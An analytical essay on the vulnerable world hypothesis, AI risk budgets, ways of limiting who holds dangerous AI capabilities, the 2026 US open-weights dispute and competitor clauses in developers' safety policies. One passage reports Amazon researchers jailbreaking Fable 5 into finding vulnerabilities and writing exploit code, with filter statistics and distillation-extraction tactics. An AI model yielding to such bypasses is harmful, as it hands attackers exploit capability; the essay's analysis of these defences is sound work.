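To stabilise a Type-1 vulnerability, states would have to intercept almost everyone who began preparing an attack. Bostrom illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears cameras and microphones around their neck. AI systems analyse the recordings as they arrive and pass anything suspicious to human officers, who can question the wearer or send police. He calculated that such a system could cover the whole world for less than 1% of global output, at $140 per person a year.

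Policing would have to be extremely reliable. If everyone on Earth had the capability, 8,000 of them were destructive, and each of those had a 10% chance of making an attempt in a given year, there would be about 800 attempts a year. If every attempt the police missed succeeded, they could miss only about one in 80,000 if the risk were to stay at 1% a year.

Bostrom thinks that after an attack had destroyed a few cities, the public might support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Even that ratio would be hard to achieve. If one person in a million were a plotter, a screening test could wrongly flag no more than one innocent person in 10,000. A test that was right 99% of the time would wrongly flag a hundred times as many.

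#### What global governance would require

Preventive policing in most countries would not be enough if a single attacker in any country could kill billions. Some authority would have to make every state monitor its citizens, including states whose constitutions protect privacy, and stop states from using the technology. Bostrom observes that, in theory, one superpower could do this if it were strong enough to impose its will on everyone else in an emergency, though he doesn't endorse this.

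He thinks it would be risky to wait for clear evidence of a vulnerability before acting. The United States and the Soviet Union both accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, yet decades of negotiation produced only limited disarmament. If a blogger explained how to misuse a new scientific result, the world might have only hours or days to respond.

Bostrom regards the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He argues that the hypothesis is one reason in favour of a surveillance state and a world government, but he does not conclude that the world should build either, and he leaves others to weigh the reasons against them.

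### Can anyone test the hypothesis?

Nielsen questions what kind of statement the vulnerable world hypothesis is, since it covers every technology people might ever invent and so no experiment could refute it. Even an invention that destroyed civilisation wouldn't prove that the destruction had been almost inevitable. He also finds it odd to define a type of civilisation mainly by what it lacks. His alternative is a "Friendly World", in which capabilities that could destroy civilisation are extremely unlikely to appear even if governance stays as it is, and he sees vulnerable and friendly worlds as ends of a continuum.

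He still takes the hypothesis seriously, because knowledge of fire, pandemics and nuclear weapons can make it more or less plausible. The definition matters less for a risk budget, because a society can ask how many people can use one capability, and how likely they are to succeed, without knowing what else is in the urn.

Nielsen also points out that a technology's danger depends on what surrounds it. Fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire engines and building codes, and a pathogen does less harm to people who are immune. The same AI model could therefore fit within a society's risk budget in one decade and exceed it in another.

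### Could fewer people become destructive?

The astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that Bostrom says little about who the apocalyptic residual are. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he argues that the group changes as people's experiences change, and that totalitarian regimes and ideologies create a significant part of it. He names this effect after Ye Wenjie, an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. He recommends research into how people come to want such destruction and how to turn them away from it.

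The mechanism is plausible, but Ćirković's main example is fictional, and he doesn't estimate how much of the residual totalitarianism accounts for. His proposal looks better under a risk budget than in Bostrom's analysis. Bostrom's 5% to 10% applies to technologies so easy to use that most of the residual would succeed. When each destructive person has only a small chance of success, halving their number roughly halves the risk. A society facing a yearly risk of 2% could get back within a 1% budget by halving the residual.

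Ćirković also rejects the idea that invention is a random draw. Technologies build on one another, so he thinks researchers could map them in advance and find the dangerous ones before anyone develops them. But attackers could use the same map. Nielsen recounts that after the weapons designer Ted Taylor remarked in an interview on how simple a crude atomic bomb could be, another physicist worked out the design. The makers of any such map would therefore need to control carefully who could read its most sensitive parts.

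### Would rival states cooperate?

The history of international politics gives reason to doubt that global governance would arrive in time. Nathan Sears, an international relations scholar, studied why states fail to act on threats to humanity, and summaries of his work are collected on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*. In his dissertation, he examined attempts to control atomic energy in the 1940s, the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention, and AI since 2014. He found that success depended mainly on whether the great powers agreed. When they feared one another more than the shared danger, they put national security first.

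Sears argued in *International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats* that humanity's ability to destroy itself overturns established ideas about security and survival. He wanted policy to protect humanity as a whole, an approach he called existential security. A later paper, *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (2025), concludes that existential security probably requires abolishing nuclear weapons, which would leave no holders to divide an allowance among.

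Three cases are too few to establish a general rule. States have sometimes solved global problems. Bostrom mentions that they phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, though that was a far smaller sacrifice than giving up a military advantage would be. Sears's findings are compatible with the vulnerable world hypothesis and, if he is right, make it more worrying, because the best remedy for a dangerous technology would be least available when states were competing to develop it.

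### Surveillance and tyranny

In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) respond to Sears and also criticise Bostrom. They warn that treating every possible danger to humanity as a security problem leads towards surveillance of the whole planet. Risks can be distant and uncertain, unlike a direct and visible threat such as an invading army, so emergency measures against risks might spread widely and never end. Hobson and Corry also ask who would decide what humanity needs, and fear that in practice it would be "a global security elite" acting through the existing hierarchy of states.

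Ćirković thinks this misreads Bostrom, whose measures become more severe only as the threat does. That reply is only partly convincing, because Bostrom also argues that a society may have to build its surveillance system before any specific danger appears, in case there is no time afterwards. He suggests keeping the system on standby and requiring several independent parties to approve its use, but accepts that its existence could make oppression more likely.

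Surveillance could even enlarge the group it was meant to stop. Ćirković describes a vicious circle in which intrusive policing gradually becomes totalitarian and radicalises more people. If surveillance doubled the size of that group, the police would have to halve the share of attacks they missed to keep the risk the same.

Nielsen proposes looking for "provably beneficial surveillance", which would let the authorities detect and suppress catastrophic risks, with very strong guarantees that people kept at least today's liberties. He is somewhat encouraged that companies like Apple have done surprisingly little harm to individuals, even though Apple knows more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about the typical citizen. But Apple cannot imprison anyone, and Nielsen doesn't offer a design for such surveillance.

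A permanent tyranny would itself be a catastrophe, so a society should count the chance of one against the same risk budget. If surveillance cut the yearly risk from attacks from 3% to 0.5% but added a 1% yearly risk of irreversible tyranny, the total would fall to about 1.5%, which is an improvement but still over a budget of 1%.

### Harmless inventions that become dangerous together

Manheim argues in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* that even if no invention could destroy civilisation by itself, a long series of harmless ones could make it so complicated and interdependent that a single shock would bring it down. He starts with a system that works only if all its components do. If the components fail independently, the chance that the system fails follows the same formula as the total risk from many actors, with components in place of actors.

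A family farm once depended on a blacksmith and some draught animals, and could borrow from neighbours if it lost them. A modern farm may rely on satellites, computer chips and remote servers that thousands of other farms also use. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that their suppliers of metallic paint all bought pigment from one factory, which had shut down.

Manheim says such failures can end in collapse only if societies cannot return to simpler systems, failures are rare enough for complexity to keep building up, and failures spread or strike many systems at once. He thinks each condition is plausible. Companies also have too little reason to prevent a wider collapse, because a company can lose no more than its own business.

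Neither preventive policing nor changing people's motives would do anything about this. Manheim, who considers his hypothesis compatible with Bostrom's, recommends investing in resilience. His hypothesis implies that a risk budget that limits each actor separately can miss dangers that arise from the connections between them. For example, a hundred companies could each keep their own systems safe while all depending on the same AI model.

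### Does today's AI meet the Type-1 definition?

Current AI probably doesn't create a Type-1 vulnerability, though it moves the world towards one. AI agents have made hacking much easier, but a typical cyberattack causes far less damage than Bostrom's definition requires. To cause that much, attackers would need to succeed a very large number of times or find a way to disable essential services for years.

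In biology, by contrast, a single engineered pathogen might be destructive enough, but making one is still difficult. In the laboratory trial, mid-2025 models made no clear difference to how many novices completed the main tasks. If newer models and automated laboratories made the work easy, the vulnerability would depend on AI, laboratory equipment and available materials together, so a society could close it by controlling any one of them well enough. Bostrom suggests, for instance, that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need their own synthesis machine.

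The lower bar of a 1% yearly budget is harder to judge. If one person in a million is destructive, 10,000 individual holders would stay within the budget even if every destructive holder was certain to cause a catastrophe within a year. But if the holders are organisations where a hundred people each can use the model unsupervised, a million people have access, and a destructive person's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe must be no more than 1%. For 100 million home users, it must be no more than 0.01%. No trial has measured that chance for any current model, because it depends on motives and materials as well as on how much the model helps.

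## Can restricting access keep the number of actors down?

The fewer actors there are, the larger each one's share of the risk budget. With a budget of 1% a year, ten actors can each run a risk of one in 995, while a thousand can each run only one in 99,500, about a hundredth as much. Ten companies are also few enough for a regulator to inspect closely.

Any one of the ten developers can end the arrangement by publishing its weights. Suppose each has an independent 10% chance of publishing a model at some dangerous capability level. The chance that at least one does is then 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. If 10,000 organisations can then run the model, the equal allowance falls to about one in a million, even for developers that kept their weights private. Each developer's chance of publishing would have to be about 0.5% to bring the chance that any of them does down to 5%. The risk also recurs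 at each new capability level. If each developer has the same 10% chance every time, the chance that none publishes at any of three levels is only 4%.

### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, worked out the mathematics of this problem. In their model, N agents who want what is best for everyone each judge the value, V, of some step with a random error, and each goes ahead if its own estimate is positive. If the step is in fact harmful, the chance that a given agent wrongly goes ahead is

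p = 1 − F(−V)

where F(x) is the chance that an error is no larger than x. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead then follows the same formula as the total risk from N actors. For example, if the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value of the step is −1, each agent has a 16% chance of making the mistake. With four agents the chance that someone makes it is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%. The agents are not too optimistic on average. The most optimistic one decides for everybody.

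People who were never given a secret can still work it out and reveal it. In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had chosen not to reveal it. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was feeding the Cold War.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which agents in this position should be more reluctant to act alone. They could pool their information, defer to the group, or demand stronger evidence. In one version of the model, the values of possible steps vary as much as agents' errors in estimating them. With two agents, each should then act only if it estimates the value at more than 0.54, and with four agents the threshold rises to 1. Agents can apply these thresholds without communicating, but each needs a rough idea of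 how many others there are.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that acting without permission has often benefited society, and points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. Giving everyone a veto would also produce the opposite error. If ten agents could each block a step whose true value was +1, at least one would wrongly block it 82% of the time. The objection is strongest for steps that people can reverse. But *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, stresses that no one can recall a model after its release, so a developer that misjudges the danger cannot undo the mistake. Bostrom and colleagues also leave self-interest out of their model, even though publishing weights can be profitable.

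### Limiting the supply of chips

Chip export controls are meant to slow the arrival of new developers. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, whose own production is limited. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in July 2026 that Chinese developers cannot build more powerful models than American ones without American chips. In a statement for Anthropic, he also supports keeping chipmaking equipment out of China, giving military competition as his main reason and the misuse of models as a secondary one.

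American chips still reach China despite export controls. According to AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US*, Chinese developers trained 100 of the 103 models they created in one year on American hardware, and smugglers reportedly brought tens to hundreds of thousands of American chips into China in 2024. In April 2026, the House Select Committee on China also described "sophisticated smuggling networks" (Pearson, 2026, *China Gets Restricted AI Chips Via Smuggling, House Panel Says*). Chinese developers' reliance on American hardware does suggest that tighter enforcement could still have an effect, because they have not yet found a substitute.

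Critics say export controls have already failed. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026), Graylin and Rosenwasser observe that the gap between Chinese and American models narrowed during three years of tightening restrictions. They think the controls may have sped this up by pushing Chinese companies to make cheaper models and give them away. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls reduced Chinese companies' computing power, but notes that DeepSeek still released a competitive model.

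The controls may have had an effect even though the gap narrowed, since it might have closed completely without them. But their effect is limited. At the sixfold yearly gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimated, cutting a developer's computing power from a tenth of the leader's to a hundredth would lengthen its wait from about 15 months to 31. Each further tenfold cut is much harder to enforce than the last and adds only another 15 months. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, likewise concludes that controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure a lasting American lead.

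The delay could also shrink. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that after Washington approved limited sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing discouraged Chinese developers from buying it so that they would have to buy Chinese chips. If China's chipmakers catch up, American controls will lose most of their effect.

### Controlling weights and vetting users

A government can also control the models themselves. The Biden administration's Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have extended export controls to model weights, but it exempted weights that developers publish, and the Trump administration began to withdraw it that May. Such a rule can keep a company from transferring a private model abroad. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls work only at the right points in the supply chain, because a developer loses control of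 its weights once it publishes them. American courts might treat a ban on publication as a restriction on speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections.

Just Security points out that controlling weights is not enough if people can get the same help through a developer's service. Vetted access addresses this by letting only approved organisations use the most dangerous version of a model. None of them becomes a holder, because the developer can still cut them off. In early 2026, Anthropic judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient for its Claude Mythos Preview model and gave it to only a handful of organisations. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that less than three months later, on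 9 June, the company released a public model of the same class, Fable 5. Mythos 5 has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards, and only trusted partners could use it, for defensive security work.

#### The order of 12 June

Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep both models from all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. This was the first time the government had applied export controls to an AI model, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June.

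The government had acted on a report from Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from this finding, but if it is correct, the order cut off all users of two models while the same capability remained available through others.

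Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights the day after the order, and Graylin and Rosenwasser treat the release as a direct response. The model must have taken months to train, so the order cannot have caused Z.ai to build it, though the order may well have helped Z.ai market it.

#### How vetted access leaks

Users can sometimes trick a model into helping them, which is called jailbreaking. Anthropic responded to the Amazon report with a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks. If a filter stopped 99% of attempts, someone who tried a hundred times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once, so a company also has to notice the failed attempts and close the account.

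Vetting also covers only one company's model, so it stops limiting who has a capability once a rival publishes an equally capable model. For hacking, open models have been four to seven months behind closed ones. Open-weight developers can extend that lag by holding back. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the risk of cyberattacks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Moonshot says its Kimi K3.1 Pro is less capable at hacking than closed models that have been public for at least three months. A developer that released only models meeting that standard would never be the first to release a dangerous hacking capability, but it would still release every one eventually.

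### Stopping distillation and theft

Followers that train on a leader's outputs (distillation) need less computing power, so chip controls and measures against distillation support each other. Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model 'Exploitation' by Chinese Rivals* (2026) reported that on 23 April 2026 the White House promised to help American developers detect distillation and share information about it.

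*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes the most detailed set of defences, which Anthropic introduced in October. The company stopped users from editing a conversation's history to draw out the model's reasoning, and blocked its older models from accessing the reasoning of newer ones. It also built a system to detect large-scale copying, cut suspicious customers' quotas and charged for some malicious requests even when they returned nothing usable. Anthropic says that these measures reduced the reasoning text others could extract by 90% to 99%, and that it banned tens of thousands of accounts. It also lost revenue and may have disrupted legitimate customers.

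Those percentages might still allow a determined copier to succeed. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained about 25 times as many tokens from Claude as it took to distil DeepSeek-R1. A 90% cut would still leave 2.5 times the DeepSeek-R1 amount, while a 99% cut would leave a quarter of it. The comparison is rough because the models differ and not all of the tokens were reasoning, but it suggests that the difference between 90% and 99% matters a great deal.

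Copiers can also move to whichever service protects itself least, so Anthropic has asked other American developers and cloud companies to adopt similar defences. Once any developer has published a model made with the help of distillation, nobody can stop others from training on its outputs. Amodei expects distillation to bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier, but not to let them overtake it. If he's right, stopping distillation would lengthen their lag but wouldn't keep them from following.

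#### Theft

All of these restrictions also depend on developers keeping their weights secure. If ten developers each have a 2% yearly chance of losing a model's weights to a thief, the chance that at least one loses them is 18% in a given year and 64% over five years. A state that steals a model and keeps it secret adds one holder, but a thief who posts it online could add thousands. Capping the number of developers at a given capability level also makes theft less likely, because thieves have fewer targets and governments have fewer developers to help protect.

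### Removing dangerous material from training data

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can instead try to ensure that the model lacks the dangerous skill. More people would still have the model, but they would not gain that skill from it.

Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced on 23 October 2026. The company had noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws during training. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related text in the general training data and to security tasks in the later trial-and-error training. It removed both but kept ordinary programming tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had to find a way to run arbitrary code on the target.

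| Model | Share of hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports Moonshot's own figures. Cutting the model's hacking skills doubled the share of tasks it failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the model would have gained 57 percentage points over its predecessor without the cut and still gained 48 with it, so the cut undid only about a sixth of the increase. Anyone who wanted the best open model for hacking could also have used DeepSeek's, which scored higher than the released Kimi.

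These scores do not directly measure how dangerous a model is. Kimi K3 solved a third of the tasks in Moonshot's test. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that when British and American government testers gave it a different set of 41 hacking tasks, it never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in 20 on average. The US standards agency NIST also found K3 well behind the best American models in a simulated attack on a company network, though K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks.

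The removal probably achieved so little because exploiting software depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Removal might work better where the danger comes from specialised facts, as in some parts of biology. But anyone with the weights can train the model further, and *Beyond the Binary* warns that such training can bypass built-in safeguards. Someone with the right data could presumably also teach a model the missing material this way.

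### The 2026 dispute over open weights

The US Commerce Department circulated draft rules to restrict Chinese open models in the summer of 2025, but officials wary of stifling innovation killed them, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). On 29 April 2026, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairs of two House committees, opened a joint investigation into the risks of Chinese models, the House Select Committee on China announced.

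Talk of a ban increased after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Within about a week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened Chinese developers with sanctions, and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, accused Moonshot of distilling an American model (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models*, 2026). Officials also discussed a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the developers. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reported that the administration backed off for the time being after Silicon Valley objected.

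The objections came from companies that otherwise disagreed. On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urged the government not to prohibit open weights. Amodei wrote a few days later that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition but do nothing about misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He supports chip controls, action against distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

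Some people distrust that position. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) quotes critics, including the Trump adviser David Sacks, who say that closer scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. Nvidia also has commercial interests in this debate, since it sells the chips that people use to run open models.

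By mid-October, the government had settled on narrower measures or was still debating them:

- In August, the White House published a framework for voluntary cooperation with AI developers. It left open models out, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).
- In September, senators were drafting a bill that would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. A company could challenge the decision in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, noted that the senators had not yet published a text.
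- On 1 October, two House members introduced a bill to stop the federal government from buying Chinese AI models or software built on them. A separate Senate proposal would apply similar limits to the Defense Department. By the middle of the month, the administration had still not blacklisted any Chinese developer over distillation, Zhou reports.

Most of these measures would change who uses Chinese models in the United States but would hardly affect how many people worldwide can run them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told CNBC, in remarks reposted by Slashdot, that Chinese open models are ultimately impossible to ban. A committee aide told CNBC that the House investigation was also examining whether the United States had a good enough open-weight strategy. If such a strategy produced open models more capable than the Chinese ones, it could increase the number of actors with frontier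 capabilities.

The Senate draft is the exception, because it could stop a developer from publishing. Its effect on the total would depend on how many developers it covered. If it stopped five of the ten developers in the earlier example, and the other five were abroad and still had a 10% chance each of publishing, the chance that at least one published would fall from 65% to 41%. But 10% is far too low for a foreign company whose business is publishing weights. If even one such company were certain to publish, the law could only delay publication until that company caught up.

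### The case for open weights

Restricting access also has drawbacks, some of which affect risk. Universities and small companies can study and adapt an open model without paying for each use or asking for permission. The July letter argues that this lets many more people find flaws and develop safeguards, while outsiders may not be able to detect failures in closed models. It adds that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that open models keep companies from depending on one provider.

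Amodei doubts that wide access always helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that a capable model might help someone quickly make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while a defence would take years to produce. The signatories' argument is more convincing for software than for biology, because a defender who finds a software flaw can often fix it. The argument also applies mainly to ordinary capabilities. A researcher can learn a lot from an open model that is a year behind the frontier, and Amodei himself calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

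#### Countries without their own models

*A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published in October 2026 by the Washington think tank CNAS, is about sovereignty, which in this debate means a country's control over the AI systems it relies on. Few countries can train a frontier model, and the June order showed how suddenly an American one could become unavailable. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that American export controls push other countries towards Chinese open models, and point out that Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have already built national models on Alibaba's open Qwen.

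Open weights don't make a country fully independent, though. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares China's strategy to Huawei's in telecoms. China gives the model away, sells the products around it and gains from the dependence this creates. But a country with a copy of the weights can still use them if relations worsen. A cap on the number of holders would take that security away, so governments that value it have reason to resist a cap.

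#### Concentration of power

If a society restricts a capability to ten companies, it has to trust those ten. The letter's signatories warn that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure and leaves a few providers in control of critical technology. A more serious worry is that a company or government could use exclusive control of a powerful system to seize power. The experts in the Delphi survey by Saeri and colleagues rated a catastrophe from power centralisation almost as likely as one from weapons and cyberattacks.

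If power centralisation counts as a catastrophe, its risk counts towards the same budget. Suppose capping the number of holders cut the yearly risk from misuse from 2% to 0.2% but raised the yearly risk of a seizure of power from 0.3% to 1%. The total would fall from about 2.3% to 1.2%, so the cap would be worthwhile, but the total would still exceed a budget of 1%. Nobody has estimated the size of either effect. Concern about centralisation applies most to restrictions that let private companies choose who gets access, and less to safety tests that any developer can take.

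#### Reach over foreign developers

The Chinese government can stop a company in Beijing from publishing a model's weights, which American law cannot do. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, developers in China must pass a security assessment before they offer a model to the public, and more than 700 models had completed the process by the end of 2025. The state could use this process to hold a model back, but Chinese companies have still become the leading publishers of open weights.

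Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggests that the United States could let into its market any model that passed tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. This would give Chinese developers a commercial reason to make their models safer, but it would not affect a developer willing to do without American customers, or a criminal who downloaded the model from a foreign website. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might cooperate on preventing biological attacks because they threaten China too.

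### Caps and delays

None of these tools can cap the number of actors permanently without the cooperation of every developer that reaches the capability.

| Tool | Route it narrows | Cap or delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | New developers training their own models | Delay, of roughly 15 months for each tenfold cut in computing |
| Controls on weights | Transfers of private models | Cap on holders of that model, until someone publishes an equal |
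| Vetted access | Misuse through a developer's service | Cap on users of that model, until someone publishes an equal |
| Measures against distillation | Followers copying a leader | Delay, of unknown length |
| Weight security | Theft | Neither alone, but the other tools fail without it |
| Removing training data | Open models acquiring the dangerous skill | Cap if the skill stays out of every open model; for hacking, a short delay at best |

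Even if every current developer agreed to keep its weights private, falling training costs would keep bringing in new developers that had not. Restrictions are therefore most useful for capabilities that only a few very expensive models have, and least useful for those an open model already provides.

A delay has some value even if nobody uses the extra time. Suppose that each holder of a new capability has a one in 100,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe, and that an open model will raise the number of holders from ten to 10,000. The risk over the first five years is about 36% if the open model arrives after six months, and about 30% if it arrives after 18 months.

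The delay reduces risk far more if people use it to prepare. Suppose defenders need 18 months to make every attack ten times less likely to succeed. If the open model arrives after six months, 10,000 holders face the old defences for a year, and the five-year risk is about 13%. If it arrives after 18 months, the defences are ready, and the risk is about 3%.

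## What happens when developers loosen or drop their own limits?

As long as new developers keep arriving, a developer that stays within its share of the risk budget has to become safer every year. Its rivals may make no such effort, and nobody can measure very small risks well enough to tell.

Suppose ten developers share a risk budget of 1% a year, so each is allowed 0.1%. Two of them ignore the scheme and run a 0.4% risk each. Together they use 0.8%, leaving 0.2% for the other eight, or 0.025% each. Those eight have broken no rule, but each must now keep its risk to a quarter of its original allowance. If the two run 0.5% each, they use the whole budget, and the other eight would have to give up dangerous models. If the two run more than that, the total exceeds the budget whatever the others do.

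In general, if k of the N developers ignore the scheme and each runs a risk q, the allowance for each of the rest is

(B − kq)/(N − k)

Three such developers, each adding 0.4% risk, would exceed a 1% budget no matter how many careful developers there are. A larger group is more likely to include at least three of them. The table assumes that each developer independently has a 10% chance of ignoring the scheme.

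| Developers | Equal allowance | Chance that at least three ignore the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 7% |
| 20 | 0.05% | 32% |
| 50 | 0.02% | 89% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 99.8% |

The careful developers also have to rely on one another. If two of the ten run a 0.4% risk and the other eight stay at 0.1%, the total is 1.6%. The eight could bring it back to 1% by all cutting their risk to 0.025%, but one that did so alone would lower the total only to a little over 1.5%, still far over budget. It would also bear the whole burden of its own improvement. Each of them therefore has a reason to wait for the others, or to abandon its limit.

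### What company policies allow

Several developers have written this possibility into their safety policies. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a GovAI policy brief, found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published frameworks took competitors' models into account, explicitly or implicitly: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. All six consider marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with a stated baseline, and their baseline can include what rivals have already released.

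#### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most explicit clause. Under it, the company may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model that crosses one of the framework's danger thresholds without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that adjusting its safeguards "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The first version of the framework, from 2023, had no such clause.

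OpenAI was still using the 2025 framework in September 2026, but was already rewriting it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classifies Astra as the company's first model to reach "Critical" for hacking, the higher of the framework's two thresholds. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds described in the framework. OpenAI did not mention the competitor clause when it announced the rewrite.

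OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, contains a stricter rule. Under this rule, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further mitigations sufficiently reduce that risk. There is no exception for what competitors do, although OpenAI itself judges what is acceptable.

#### Anthropic

Anthropic has changed its approach more than once. According to GovAI, it promised in 2023 to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. It allowed itself to loosen its limits because of a competitor only in an "extreme emergency". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. But since October 2024 the policy had included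 a broader exception. If another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small", as quoted by Williams and colleagues. It would then admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to act.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July, no longer contains that exception or the unconditional commitment it applied to. Anthropic now lists the protections it plans to provide whatever its rivals do, and separately lists the stricter ones it thinks the whole industry needs. It says of the stricter ones that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In some areas it expects to meet both standards. For example, it says it will maintain or improve its current protections against people with basic technical training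 who want to make biological or chemical weapons. Its 2025 policy would have let it weaken these protections if a rival had weaker ones.

Anthropic can still use a competitor's behaviour as a reason to go ahead. If it believes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and its case for continuing relies partly on how much risk it adds to what rivals already pose, it must publish what it knows about rivals' models and safeguards and explain how the comparison affected its decision. If the comparison plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report.

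#### Other developers

Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of safety protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025 but kept a narrower exception, under which it may reduce security for a model whose capabilities do not differ meaningfully from those of public models with weaker security. It also described its security recommendations as "of limited social utility" unless the whole field applied them.

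In February 2025, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon defined danger partly by comparing a model with what was already available. A model met Meta's critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. Microsoft considered how much a model added to existing tools, including open-weight models, and Amazon asked whether a model gave more help than existing tools and public research. Under definitions like these, a capability can stop counting as dangerous once somebody else has released it, so a company may never have to decide to relax its safeguards.

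### Do the risks overlap or add up?

The companies' reasoning depends on their models' risks overlapping. If a terrorist can already get the same help from a rival's poorly protected model, a company's stronger safeguards may not prevent any harm.

Suppose ten people a year try to build a weapon with a model's help. Each has a one in 1,000 chance of success with a poorly protected model and a one in 10,000 chance with a well-protected one. If all ten use the poorly protected model, the yearly risk is about 1%, and a second developer adds no risk by dropping its safeguards. But if only six of them know about that model and the other four use a better-known, well-protected one, the risk is about 0.64%. If the developer of the better-known model then drops its safeguards, the risk rises to about 1%, an increase of more than half.

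Williams and colleagues argue that when a developer loosens its limits to match a less careful rival with an equally capable model, misuse risk stays the same only if attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. They consider the first two conditions questionable. They consider the third unlikely because one model may be good at a step where the other is weak, and they cite 2024 research on how people can misuse combinations of models that are safe individually.

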